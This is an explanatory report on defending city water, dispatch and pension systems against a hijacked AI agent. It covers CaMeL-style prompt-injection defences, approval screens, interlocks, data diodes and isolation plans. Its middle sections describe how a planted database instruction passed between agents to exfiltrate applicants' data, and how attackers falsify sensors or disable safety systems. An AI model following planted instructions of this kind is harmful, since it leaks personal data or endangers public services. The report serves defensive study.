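The gateway limits what a hijacked agent can do, while other designs try to stop hostile text from determining the agent's actions. The best known is CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to divide an agent's work between two language models.

In the pension office, a clerk might ask the agent to update a member's address from a letter. One model, the planner, receives the clerk's request and descriptions of the available tools, but never the letter. It writes a short program that opens the letter, extracts the new address, finds the member and saves the address. A second model, which has no tools, extracts the address from the letter. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the program and passes the address from one step to the next without showing it to the planner.

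A demand in the letter to change the bank account can't add a step to the program, because the planner has never read the letter. The letter can still supply a false address. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL deals with this by labelling each value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a rule to those labels. For example, the fund could forbid the agent to save a bank account number that came from a letter.

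#### Test results

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that, in the original tests, CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, with comparable task performance. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues tested whether this protection holds when several agents work together. They divided AgentDojo's tools among specialised agents under a coordinating agent and ran 949 attacks on each model in each configuration.

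| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Most of the average improvement comes from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. No attack worked against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so the benchmark couldn't measure any benefit for that model. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against calling GPT-5.5 immune, since attackers who adapt their methods have beaten every frontier model in large tests. The 949 failures are also statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. CaMeL's advantage for a strong model is that its protection comes from the system's structure, not from the model recognising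 an attack.

Agents complete fewer tasks with that protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the drop on AssetOpsBench, in which a coordinating agent and four specialists handle questions about industrial equipment. They removed 29 impossible tasks, leaving 112. Putting CaMeL on each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The tasks become harder partly because the planner has to write its program before it sees any results. The researchers had to add descriptions of what each tool returns, and a city would need to do the same for its own software.

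The researchers tested attacks only on the office-style tasks, so the industrial benchmark shows CaMeL's drawbacks but not how well it would protect a plant.

#### How an instruction crosses between agents

The few attacks that got past CaMeL on individual agents all worked the same way. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated the method separately with three agents running GPT-5.2. A user asked the coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack, a messaging service. The coordinator got the data from a database agent and passed a summary to a notification agent. The database contained a planted instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

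CaMeL kept the planted text away from the planners of the database agent and the coordinator. But the coordinator put the summary inside its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. Although every agent had followed CaMeL's rules, the notification agent's planner read the planted instruction and added a step that emailed the data out.

Multi-CaMeL fixes this by giving agents two channels. One carries instructions, and the interpreter keeps out anything derived from a tool's output. The other carries data, which the receiving planner can use by name but can't read. On AssetOpsBench, this lowered success by another 3.2 points on average, and 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

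The finding complicates NCSC-NZ's suggestion to use separate agents for coordinating, reading and acting. In the imaginary city, that would keep the agent that opens letters away from the pension database. But if the reading agent sends the acting agent a summary in plain sentences, instructions from a hostile letter may still reach an agent with write access.

#### What the guarantee excludes

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add an action to the plan, but the text can still influence which of the planned actions the agent takes. If the plan is to raise the dose when a report describes muddy water and lower it when the report describes clear water, a false report can make the agent change the dose in the wrong direction.

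The other gap is false values. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any rules about data, because any choice of rules would have been arbitrary. Their results therefore don't show how well such rules would stop a false bank account or chlorine reading. If a rule checks only where a reading came from, a wrong reading from a drifting analyser would still pass, because the analyser is the approved source.

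CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted. Even without any hostile text, it can produce a bad plan if a clerk asks for something harmful or the planner misinterprets a reasonable request. An outsider with a stolen key can access the pension database without going through CaMeL.

Later designs close some of these gaps. CaMeLoT checks the plan before the agent does anything. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. For the water plant, the corresponding rule would be

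Always(write chlorine target ⇒ operator has approved)

The arrow means "only if". CaMeLoT turns the plan into a map of every path the program could take, then searches for one that writes without approval. If it finds one, it gives the planner that path as an example of what to fix. It simplifies loops to keep the map finite, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan. A plan that passes will ask for approval before writing, but the operator may still approve without looking at the number.

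*SPA* (2026) covers agents that keep notes between tasks. The system keeps a label on stored material, so a note based on an outsider's letter is still treated as untrusted a week later. The planner can refer to the note without reading it. In tests, stronger protection again meant fewer completed tasks.

### What human approval can catch

An operator can notice things that a fixed limit misses, such as a request to raise the chlorine on a day when the river is clear, but only if the operator sees more than the agent's explanation. A useful screen would show the current and proposed targets, every change in the past day, the readings behind the proposal and a recent hand test. The gateway should take these figures from the plant's records, since a hijacked agent could supply false ones with a convincing reason.

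NCSC-NZ says that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. It suggests having several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and having a person approve high-stakes ones as well. But agents that read the same false report may all reach the same wrong conclusion, so approval from three agents could provide little more protection than approval from one.

#### Routine acceptance

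Suppose the agent makes one proposal an hour, and one proposal a year is harmful. The operators then review 8,760 proposals to catch the harmful one, which takes 48 minutes a day at two minutes each. An operator who approved everything without looking would be right more than 99.98% of the time, and no one could tell from the daily results that the operator wasn't checking.

CISA's AI principles warn that operators who rely on AI can miss what it misses and lose the skills to run equipment by hand. They also warn that false alarms add to operators' mental load. CISA gives no error rates for these problems. OpenAI's staff showed a related failure in June, when they explained away an alert as a known test. They were judging an alert rather than a request for approval, but an operator faces the same temptation to assume a proposal is routine when it looks like yesterday's.

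A utility could estimate how much protection operator approval adds by occasionally inserting a false proposal that the gateway would never carry out. If operators caught eight of ten, their miss rate would be roughly 20%. Requiring two people to approve each proposal would cut that to 4% (0.2 × 0.2) only if their mistakes were independent, and two operators looking at the same false reading would probably make the same mistake.

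The city could instead require fewer approvals so that operators can study each request more carefully. If changes of 0.05 mg/L or less go through automatically, and 20 of the day's 24 proposals are that small, the operators have only four to study. But 20 changes of 0.05 mg/L in the same direction add up to 1.0 mg/L, the agent's entire range. The gateway would therefore need a daily limit on the total change made without approval.

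#### The cost of waiting

A correct proposal can also arrive while the operator is busy. In the hypothetical water plant, 250 cubic metres of water would pass through at the old dose during a half-hour wait. That is an eighth of the storage tank, so the delay would make little difference in most conditions. The city can keep the old target and call another operator.

A day's wait is usually harmless for a new pension account, but an ambulance can't wait that long. Suppose the agent correctly notices that a crew is heading for the wrong street, and the dispatcher takes two minutes to approve the correction. By the rule of thumb given earlier, two minutes without chest compressions could lower the chance of surviving a cardiac arrest by roughly 14 to 20%. The dispatch system could show the crew both addresses immediately, marked as unconfirmed, while somebody checks.

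NCSC-NZ recommends that an uncertain agent stop and refer the matter to a person by default. That default suits pensions better than dispatch, where doing nothing can also hurt someone. CISA's zero trust guide warns that if staff have to request access each time and it arrives too slowly, they set up unofficial ways around it, which leaves the plant with a connection that nobody monitors.

### The official guidance and its uptake

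Much of this advice comes from three government documents published within five months.

| Guidance | Published by | Covers | Advice most relevant to the city |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in operational technology, 3 December 2025 | Nine agencies from seven countries | AI in plants, including language models and agents | Keep language models out of safety decisions and retain a way to run without AI |
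| Zero trust in operational technology, 29 April 2026 | Five US agencies and departments | Access to plant networks and equipment | Separate office and plant logins and grant access only when needed |
| Agentic AI, 1 May 2026 | Six agencies from five countries | AI agents in office IT | Use agents only for low-risk tasks |

The December document sets out four principles: understand AI, consider whether the plant needs it, establish who is responsible for it, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely. CISA and its partners want operators to consider whether an established technology would do the job before choosing AI. They recommend testing away from live equipment and setting thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation. Their example of good monitoring is a maintenance system with read-only access, which can do much less than the city's agent.

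A zero-trust system checks identity, context and risk before trusting a user or device, even one already inside the network. Its designers assume that an intruder has already got in. The April guide calls copying the office version of zero trust into a plant "neither reasonable nor feasible", because a security check that blocks an operator can cause an accident. It recommends that engineers and safety staff review changes to access rules as they would review other changes to the plant. The guide doesn't cover AI agents, and the "agents" it mentions are monitoring programs installed on computers.

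NCSC-NZ wants an agent to prove its identity again before every privileged action, but CISA's zero trust guide prefers methods that let a plant keep running when a certificate expires. Many controllers can't check a certificate anyway. A gateway can partly satisfy both by requiring proof of identity from the agent without changing the controller or the operators' own access.

Even with a gateway, letting a language-model agent propose chlorine doses would go against the May guidance.

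The December document states that following it is voluntary. WaterISAC's *(TLP:CLEAR) CISA Guidance* (2026) passed the April guide on to the water industry a day after its release, so utilities could have read it, but that doesn't show that any of them changed an account. All three documents offer expert judgement, and none reports a trial comparing plants that follow the advice with plants that don't. About half of utilities in the industry survey mentioned earlier had no active AI policy, so many had probably not yet decided what an agent's account should allow.

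## Protections inside the plant

A harmful request may bypass the gateway in front of the plant, or an operator may approve it. The city then depends on protections its engineers have built into the controllers, wiring and pumps, and on people who can run the equipment by hand. Most of these protections work the same way no matter who sent a command, so they can stop an agent with a valid login.

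### Limits in the controller

The PLC that runs the dosing pump can have its own permitted range. The invented city's engineers might program it to reject any chlorine target outside 1.0 to 4.0 mg/L, which leaves operators room to raise the dose in a storm. If a hijacked agent gets past the gateway and sends a target of 50 mg/L, the PLC keeps the previous target.

The agent could get around this limit if its account also had permission to change it or to load a new program into the controller. *Integrating Cyber-Informed Engineering into Process Automation* (Lampe and Gold, 2025), a guide from the US government's Idaho National Laboratory, notes that a controller's data values may be readable and writable by default. It advises engineers to make a value read-only if nobody needs to write to it over the network. Engineers could do this for the chlorine target's upper limit, although the target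 itself has to stay writable.

Lampe and Gold also explain that an attacker can interfere with a control loop by falsifying its inputs, its program or its outputs. Suppose the plant aims for a residual of 0.5 mg/L and an attacker makes the analyser's reading stick at zero. The target is within its limits, but the controller runs the pump at full speed because the reading stays below the target. A second limit, on pump speed, would cap the dose, but an attacker who can rewrite the controller's program can remove both limits.

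### Interlocks

An interlock responds to a condition in the plant. The flow switch described earlier stops the chemical feed when the water stops moving, even if an agent with a valid login has just told the pump to start.

Engineers can build an interlock in software or in wiring, and the choice matters if an intruder reaches the controller. *Integrating Cyber-Informed Engineering into Enterprise Risk Management* (Ohrt, Wright and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a fictional utility serving 500,000 people. Switching a well pump off and on too quickly can shear the impeller, the part that pushes the water, off its shaft. The utility's older wells have a physical timer relay that forces a pause before the pump restarts, but several newer wells use a timer in the PLC's program instead. An intruder who could change the program could remove the pause, so the utility fits relays at those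 wells too.

A wired interlock can still fail. In the accident in Sandy, Utah, the flow switch was faulty. A technician may bypass a relay during repairs and forget to reconnect it. Any interlock also acts only at its trip point, so it doesn't prevent a harmful condition below that point, which is the kind of condition PLCBench's agents were trying to create.

### Independent sensors

Two more analysers would probably have exposed the false reading in the earlier example, which was 0.5 mg/L too high. Lampe and Gold suggest voting, in which the controller uses the reading that two out of three sensors agree on. If the true residual were 0.3 mg/L, the three analysers would show 0.8, 0.3 and 0.3 mg/L. The controller would use 0.3 and raise an alarm about the 0.8 reading.

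If each of three analysers is wrong 1% of the time and their faults are unrelated, two or more are wrong at once about 0.03% of the time. The agent can't use its login to affect the vote unless its account can write sensor values or recalibrate the analysers. But three analysers on one sampling pipe all give wrong readings when the pipe clogs, and an intruder who controls a network link carrying all three readings can falsify them together.

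Weighing the chemical tank avoids some of these shared faults. In *Cyber-Informed Engineering Water Booster Pump Station Case Study Slides*, Lampe and Wright (2024) ask how a utility would know that its remotely controlled chlorinator had dispensed any chemical, and what staff would do if the system reported that an empty tank was full. A scale under the tank, with a dial that staff can read on the spot, would help with both. The invented plant normally uses 6.25 litres of stock an hour, so a drop of 100 litres in an hour would show an overdose whatever the analysers read.

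### Safety instrumented systems and the Triton attack

A safety instrumented system has its own sensors, logic and actuators, and its only task is to bring the process to a safe state. In the invented plant, this could be a separate analyser and controller that cut the dosing pump's power when chlorine gets too high. If the safety controller accepts no commands from SCADA, an agent with a SCADA login can't switch it off. The controller would respond the same way to a bad set-point, a broken pump or a rewritten PLC.

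The safe state is harder to choose for a waterworks than for a machine that can simply stop. Cutting power to the chlorine pump ends an overdose, but water then flows towards the town with no new chlorine. The system could also close the plant's outlet, but taps and fire hydrants will run dry if the outlet stays closed for long.

Intruders attacked a safety system of this kind at a petrochemical plant in the Middle East in June and August 2017. This account draws mainly on the FBI's public summary, *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022). The intruders moved from the office network through the control network to the safety controllers, where they installed a malicious program called Triton. In August several safety controllers detected an anomaly and the plant shut down automatically. Investigators found Triton while looking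 into the shutdown. A US indictment alleges two emergency shutdowns, according to SecurityWeek. The US government attributes Triton to a Russian state research institute.

The FBI describes no injuries. Disabling a safety system hurts people only if something else goes wrong in the plant, but the intruders had already moved through the control network and might have been able to cause that second failure too. The FBI concluded that the attack could have killed people if the plant had entered an unsafe condition.

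The shutdown is evidence that safety controllers can fail safely when something interferes with them. But bugs in Triton caused the anomaly, and a better program might have stayed hidden. A programming error also stopped ZionSiphon, the program aimed at Israeli water plants. Triton involved no AI agent.

The FBI recommends keeping safety systems on an isolated network and their controllers in locked cabinets. The computers that engineers use to program the controllers should never connect to any other network. Some safety controllers also have a physical key switch, and the FBI recommends that operators' screens show an alarm whenever it is set to the programming position. A hijacked agent can't turn a key, but the switch gives no protection if an engineer leaves it in that position to save time.

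### What happens when one login disables several layers

Engineers estimate the combined effect of several protections with a layers-of-protection calculation. They multiply the frequency of dangerous errors by the probability that each protection fails when needed. For example, a hypothetical plant has one dangerous error a year. The operator fails to correct it one time in ten, an interlock fails one time in ten, and a separate safety system fails one time in a hundred.

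1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 harmful events a year

That is an average of once every 10,000 years. If the agent also uses its account to silence alarms and change the interlock's trip point, the operator gets no warning and the interlock never acts, so only the safety system remains.

| What the agent's access disables | Calculation | Harmful events a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 | 0.0001 |
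| Operator response and interlock, in 5% of errors | 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 | about 0.0006 |
| Operator response and interlock, every time | 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.01 | 0.01 |
| All three protections, every time | 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 |

With two protections gone, the expected rate is a hundred times higher, or one harmful event a century. Even if the shared access removes both protections in only one error in twenty, the rate is about six times the original figure, and most of the risk comes from those errors. Multiplying the three probabilities is valid only if the failure of one protection doesn't make the others more likely to fail. A city can therefore reduce the risk more by removing the agent's access to the alarm settings than by buying a slightly more reliable interlock.

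These probabilities describe accidents. A safety system with a failure probability of 0.01 might be out of order for 1% of the year, or about 3.7 days. A valve would get stuck on one of those days only by chance, but an attacker can wait for one. The city's agent reads maintenance tickets, so someone who hijacks it might find out when a contractor plans to switch the safety system off. An attacker can also study a protection until they find a way past it, and it may then fail every time.

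The starting figure has the same weakness. A plant can count its past errors, but its records don't show how often someone will attack it next year or how often a new AI agent will make mistakes. An agent that misreads a report may repeat the mistake every hour until somebody stops it.

Staff at Ohrt and colleagues' fictional utility consider a cyberattack so certain that they measure risk by the consequences alone. They don't have to invent an attack rate, but this approach gives them little help in choosing between a protection against a common attack and one against a rare attack that would do the same damage.

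### Cyber-informed engineering

Engineers can limit the damage from an attack without knowing how likely the attack is. Idaho National Laboratory developed cyber-informed engineering for this purpose. According to Menser (2025) in *Securing water systems against cyber-threats*, the method assumes that determined attackers will get in however many safeguards a system has, so engineers should design the system to suffer little damage or fail safely. The first of the method's twelve principles is to identify the worst consequences, initially without asking how likely they are or how an attacker would cause them.

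The laboratory teaches the method with a fictional water utility whose booster pumps maintain water pressure across a large area. The utility wants to control the pumps through a cloud service. In Lampe and Wright's version, the software supplier and the cloud provider both pass a thorough security review, but the engineers still assume that an attacker gets through. In their worst case, the attacker switches the pumps on and off until they break, causing an 18-month outage.

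The engineers look for a protection that works by physics, stays off the network and is visible to anyone at the station. They choose a timer relay like the ones at Ohrt and colleagues' wells. An agent with valid credentials could send "on" and "off" all day, and the pump would still restart only as often as the relay allowed. To get around it, someone would have to visit the station or wait for the relay to fail. An attacker could still leave all the pumps off, but the utility expects to lose little because staff can run them manually.

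The team had also considered pumps with a variable-speed drive controlled over the network. It chose a simple on-off relay because the station didn't need different speeds, and the simpler design gave an intruder fewer settings to change. A plant that needs variable speeds would lose efficiency with an on-off relay. Lampe and Gold suggest considering a drive that staff configure with physical switches on its casing.

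Ohrt and colleagues propose a hardwired relay that prevents anyone from switching the chemical feed pumps at the wells on or off through SCADA. This would block the city's agent, but operators would lose the same control. *Cyber-Informed Engineering Workbook* (Wright and Lampe, 2024) describes a small utility whose staff may have to travel one or two hours to reach a remote station. A fault that an operator could once have corrected from a screen might continue for that whole drive.

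The invented plant's small dosing pump is another protection of this kind, because no credential can make it deliver more than its capacity. People can still undermine it by installing a bigger pump or filling the tank with stronger stock. If a supplier delivers stock at twice the usual strength, the highest possible dose doubles. Slides from the American Public Works Association (APWA) apply the same idea to burst pipes, with a pressure switch after each pump connected directly to the pump's controller.

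WaterISAC's *OT/ICS Security* (2021) recommended independent physical safety systems, and Idaho now gives utilities a financial reason to consider them. Menser reports that the state favors water grant applications that include cyber-informed engineering, and that 45% of respondents to its letters of interest planned to include it. Ohrt, whose consulting firm works with the laboratory on the method, told Menser that 80% of the necessary changes are relatively straightforward.

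There is less evidence about how much the method reduces harm. The utilities in the laboratory's worked examples are fictional, and the reduced risk scores in Ohrt and colleagues' case are estimates made within that exercise. The argument for a timer relay depends mainly on how rapid switching affects a pump, which engineers can test without waiting for an attack.

### Links that carry data only one way

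The city's agent needs chlorine readings, but it may not need a path for sending commands. A data diode is a device that physically lets data travel in only one direction. In a common design, a light source on the plant's side sends data through an optical fibre to a light sensor on the office's side. The office side has nothing that can send light back. Even if a hijacked agent had every password in the plant, its commands couldn't cross this link.

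A firewall rule can permit only outgoing connections, but the rule is software, so an administrator can change it by mistake or on an intruder's behalf. Most connections also need replies, so a firewall that lets the plant open a connection to the office usually lets the office's replies back in. A read-only account also depends on a software rule, and someone with enough authority can give it permission to write.

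The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) says that using network settings to separate vital systems from other networks is "minimally effective". One example is the virtual local area network, which divides traffic into groups that share the same switches. The directorate accepts this kind of separation as a temporary measure but wants operators to move to physical separation or strong encryption.

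A diode also causes problems for the plant, because many programs wait for the receiver to confirm that data has arrived, and a diode blocks the confirmation. The directorate warns that a badly installed diode can disrupt operations by dropping these exchanges, and tells operators to get expert advice before installing one. The usual remedy is extra software on each side of the diode. On the sending side it gives the program the reply it is waiting for, and on the other side it rebuilds the data for the receiver.

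With a diode in place, the agent could recommend a chlorine target, but an operator would have to type it into SCADA. That adds work and the risk of a typing error, which may have caused the Oldsmar incident. A hijacker could still copy readings and mislead the operator, as with read-only access. A forgotten modem on the plant side would also bypass the diode.

### The CI Fortify advice

Besides using a diode to limit one connection all the time, a utility can prepare to cut every outside connection in a crisis. This is the aim of CI Fortify, a government programme for critical infrastructure. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) gave operators high-level recommendations, and CISA launched an American version on 5 May 2026. According to *CISA’s CI Fortify Initiative Signals a Shift*, an article in the energy trade magazine POWER, CISA tells operators to assume that attackers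 already have some access to their control networks and that phone, internet and supplier connections may fail.

On 28 July 2026 the Australian directorate and partners in the United States, Britain and Canada published detailed advice on isolation. The advice followed a year of consultation, according to iTnews' *ASD to critical infra*, and wasn't a response to the previous day's attacks on more than 30 Minnesota water utilities.

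The directorate distinguishes physical separation from isolation. A physically separate control network shares no active equipment, such as switches or servers, with other networks. Isolation is the ability to disconnect and keep the service running. A plant with its own switches could still be unable to isolate itself, for example if its operators' logins depend on a server in the city office.

The advice includes a graduated five-step plan for a fictional electricity company. The table applies those steps to the imaginary city, whose agent runs on a server in the city office.

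| Step | Effect in the imaginary city |
|---|---|
| 1. Stop remote workers' access to the control network | Staff and contractors can't log in from home; the agent still can from the office |
| 2. Stop remote access from the organisation's own premises | The agent loses its login to SCADA |
| 3. Cut all links between control and other networks | Readings stop reaching the office, including the agent |
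| 4. Cut less important links to other control networks | The plant loses some data from neighbouring utilities |
| 5. Isolate the control network completely | The plant runs without outside connections |

Under this plan, the agent keeps its access through the first step. The city could suspend that access earlier if operators can set the chlorine themselves. The directorate wants operators to decide in advance what would trigger each step. A manager who must decide during an attack whether the evidence justifies cutting a link may wait too long.

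Isolation can also disrupt a plant by cutting off services it needs. Besides the login server, a plant may rely on the office for backups or on the internet for the correct time. The directorate recommends testing the isolation of all vital systems together, since a test of one system may miss what it needs from another. It also wants a paper copy of the plan, which staff can read when the network is down. During a long isolation, software goes without security updates and staff bring in data on USB drives, which can also carry malicious programs.

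Disconnecting the plant doesn't undo changes an intruder has already made. If the agent has lowered the chlorine target, it stays low. A malicious program inside a controller can keep running without outside instructions. Operators therefore have to check set-points, alarm limits and controller programs against trusted copies. CISA has made recovery the second aim of its programme, alongside isolation. POWER reports that recovery includes backing up critical files and practising how to replace systems.

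CISA's recommended isolation period is weeks to months, and iTnews reports a three-month target in Australia. Heidi Hutchison, a senior official at the directorate, told iTnews that a business might manage without its billing system for a week or two, but that three months would force it to work out which systems it really needs. She called full isolation "probably the last measure of resilience". At its normal dose, the invented plant would use 13,500 litres of chlorine stock in 90 days, so it would still need deliveries and a way to order them.

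The advice suits a large, compact plant better than a small utility with scattered pumps. The directorate lists large organisations and government as its audience and accepts that complete physical isolation may not be feasible at dispersed sites. For those sites, it recommends strong encryption on separate devices and a plan for losing the link. In the United States, the programme isn't binding regulation, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *CISA’s “CI Fortify” Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*.

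Many utilities also have simpler problems to fix first. Greig (2026), in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*, reports that much of the equipment affected in this year's attacks on American water systems should never have been on the internet. Some of it had default passwords or none, and much of it was not separated from other networks. A small town would probably gain more from fixing these problems this month than from starting with a three-month isolation plan.

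### Running the plant by hand

Once the plant is isolated, or its software is no longer trustworthy, operators may have to run it using the controls on the equipment itself. Many pumps have a switch marked Hand, Off and Auto. In Auto, the pump follows the controller. If the switch is wired directly into the pump's circuit, turning it to Hand or Off overrides the controller, so the agent can't use its login to control the pump. If the switch only sends a request to the controller, a rewritten program can ignore it.

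Manual control can also be dangerous because it may bypass the interlocks in the controller's program along with the agent's commands. Pumps in manual mode contributed to the accident in Sandy and to the fictional one in the Massachusetts training form. A plant therefore needs some protections that work in every switch position, such as a wired flow switch.

Aliquippa's water authority kept its service going manually after the 2023 attack. Menser explains that many American utilities can do this easily because their equipment is old and analogue, but that they will lose this advantage as they replace it with networked controls. Some communities also switched to manual operation after the Minnesota attacks, according to National Law Review's *Cyber-Attack Downs More Than 30 Water Utilities Simultaneously* (2026).

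Accounts conflict on how the attack affected Minnesota's residents. National Law Review reports that some communities asked people to use less water because little was left in storage. Help Net Security's *Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota water utilities* reports that no city had asked residents to change how they used their drinking water. The two accounts may describe different times, or officials may have distinguished a request to save water from a warning that it was unsafe.

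Manual operation takes a lot of people. One post staffed around the clock needs 168 hours of work a week, or 4.2 employees working 40 hours each, before anyone takes leave or falls ill. Suppose a utility also has six remote stations that each need a visit every eight hours, and each visit takes two hours including travel. That is 12 hours of work in every eight-hour shift, so the utility needs two people on the road at all times, or another 8.4 employees. A small town may have fewer employees than that in its whole water department.

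In Lampe and Wright's case, the utility arranges a contract that can staff manual operation for up to two weeks, after which it would need emergency workers. A three-month isolation would leave about 11 weeks to cover. Neighbouring utilities could lend staff, unless the same attack has hit them. Danahy warns that manual operation fails once several simultaneous problems overwhelm the staff, and recommends rehearsing it at peak demand with the controls locked.

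Equipment that people can run by hand is also of little use if they have forgotten how. Ohrt and colleagues' fictional utility could physically run without automation indefinitely, but so many experienced employees had left that managers didn't know whether the current staff could do it. The utility updated its procedures, wrote instructions for shutting down and restarting plants, and scheduled regular exercises. The staff then practised running the most critical sites without automation.

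The imaginary city could keep its operators in practice by switching the agent off for one day a month and having each shift test the water, calculate the dose and set the pump by hand. A supervisor should compare some of the written results with independent samples to catch made-up entries like those at Walkerton.

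## One compromise across many services

A city can train its own operators to run one plant by hand, but it can't count on borrowing staff from its neighbours if their plants fail on the same day. The scenario's most demanding assumption is that the imaginary city has given one agent accounts for water, dispatch and pensions. In many places a county dispatches the ambulances, a separate authority supplies the water and a state runs the pension fund, so no single office could give one agent all three accounts.

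If all three bodies hired the same company to run their agents, an intruder who got into that company might still reach all three services, along with the company's customers in other cities.

### What separate services can share

The table lists five things that otherwise separate services might share. An identity provider checks logins for many systems. An agent platform is hosted software that runs agents for many customers and may store their credentials. An update channel is how a supplier sends new software or settings to its customers' machines.

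| Shared part | How a compromise could spread | What could contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity provider | An intruder creates logins that every connected system accepts | Plant logins that don't depend on the provider |
| Remote-support contractor | An intruder uses the contractor's saved logins for each customer | Connections that the customer opens only for a job |
| Agent platform | An intruder copies many agents' credentials or changes their instructions | Credentials that each customer stores and can cancel |
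| Language model | The same hostile text works on many agents | Different tools and permissions for each agent |
| Update channel | One bad update reaches every machine | Release in stages |

Two cities that use the same model share its weaknesses, but neither city's agent can log in to the other's systems. Anthropic's computer-use test of Opus 5 suggests that an attack that works on one agent may fail on another. A shared agent platform is more dangerous if it stores everyone's credentials, because an intruder could then use the logins directly, without using hostile text to manipulate the agents.

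### How far municipalities share suppliers

Sweden offers the clearest case of municipalities relying on one company. In August 2025 attackers broke into Miljödata, which supplies 80% of the country's municipalities, according to *200 Swedish municipalities impacted by a major cyberattack on IT provider* (Paganini, 2025). The attack reportedly affected around 200 of Sweden's 290 municipalities, according to Digital Watch's *Cyberattack on IT supplier affects hundreds of Swedish municipalities and regions*. Digital Watch's *IMY investigates major ransomware attack on Swedish IT supplier* reports that the attackers exposed personal data on 1.5 million people. But Miljödata's systems held staff records, such as medical certificates and injury reports, so the attack doesn't show that Swedish towns share a supplier for water controls or dispatch.

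Email is easier to study because anyone can look up which company receives an organisation's mail. *European critical dependencies*, a survey reposted on a discussion site, put Microsoft's share of municipal mail at 77% in Finland, 64% in Norway and about 4% in Germany. A town that uses Microsoft for email may also use it for staff logins, but its water plant could have separate accounts. Complexity Science Hub's *Email Providers of Austrian Municipalities*, a map of about 2,100 towns, warns that mail records show where mail goes, not necessarily where a town keeps its data.

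Some towns could also buy most of their computing from one contractor. The website that carries VC3's *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026) advertises managed IT, cybersecurity and AI services to municipalities, though this doesn't show how many towns buy all three. Services with different suppliers can still share a weakness. Fortune (2026) reported that the Minnesota water attacks involved similar types of technology, but that investigators had not determined whether one culprit was responsible.

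Recent attacks on single cities show both outcomes. In August 2026 malicious software disrupted 911 call routing, police and fire dispatch, records and other services in Suisun City, California, a city of about 30,000. The city shut down its whole network to contain the attack, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Suisan City, California, Responds to Cyber Incident* (2026). In October 2026 an incident in Columbia, South Carolina, disrupted permits and service requests, but 911, water and online payments kept working, according to DysruptionHub's *Network security incident disrupts Columbia’s online services in South Carolina* (2026).

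A Bavarian utility also kept its water and electricity running after attackers encrypted its office network in September, according to *Cyberattack encrypts systems at Bavarian municipal utility* (Martin, 2026). The utility may have had a separate control network, or the attackers may not have tried to reach the controls.

Nobody appears to have published a count of the water plants, dispatch centres and pension funds that rely on the same identity provider, contractor or agent platform. No documented city has an agent with accounts like the imaginary city's. Route Fifty's commentary gives examples of separate agents for permits, finance and public safety. The scenario is technically possible, and the Swedish case makes a shared supplier plausible, but the evidence doesn't show how common either arrangement is.

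### Thirty utilities with the same average risk

Suppose a region has 30 water utilities, each with a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year. The expected number of failures is 30 × 0.01 = 0.3 a year, whether the utilities fail separately or together.

If failures are independent, the chance that at least ten utilities fail in the same year is

P(at least 10) = Σ C(30, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(30 − k), for k from 10 to 30

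C(30, k) is the number of ways to choose which *k* utilities fail. There are about 30 million ways to choose ten, but the chance that any particular ten all fail is tiny, so if utilities fail independently, the chance of at least ten failures is about 2.5 in ten trillion. If one shared fault with a 1% chance of happening each year disables all 30 utilities, the chance is 1%.

| Arrangement | Expected failures a year | Chance of any failure | Chance of at least ten | Chance of all 30 |
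|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 0.3 | 26% | 2.5 in ten trillion | Practically zero |
| One supplier for all 30 | 0.3 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Three independent suppliers, ten utilities each | 0.3 | 3% | 3% | One in a million |

A utility manager who looks only at their own plant would see the same 1% in every row. But the region would deal with a single failed utility about one year in four in the first case, and with 30 at once about one year in a hundred in the second.

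Real utilities fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose each one's risk comes mostly from its own faults, but a shared fault with a 0.1% yearly chance can also disable them all. The chance of at least ten failures is then about 0.1%, roughly four billion times what it would be if the failures were independent. A region that estimates its risk from past breakdowns could easily miss the shared fault, because such a rare event would probably not appear in its records.

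These probabilities are invented. The calculation also treats a year as one event, although ten failures spread over twelve months would be much easier to handle than ten on one morning.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed computers around the world. No attacker or AI agent was involved. CrowdStrike's program, Falcon, runs partly in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, so it can watch for malicious programs and stop them. When an ordinary program fails, usually only that program closes, but a fault in the kernel can crash the whole computer.

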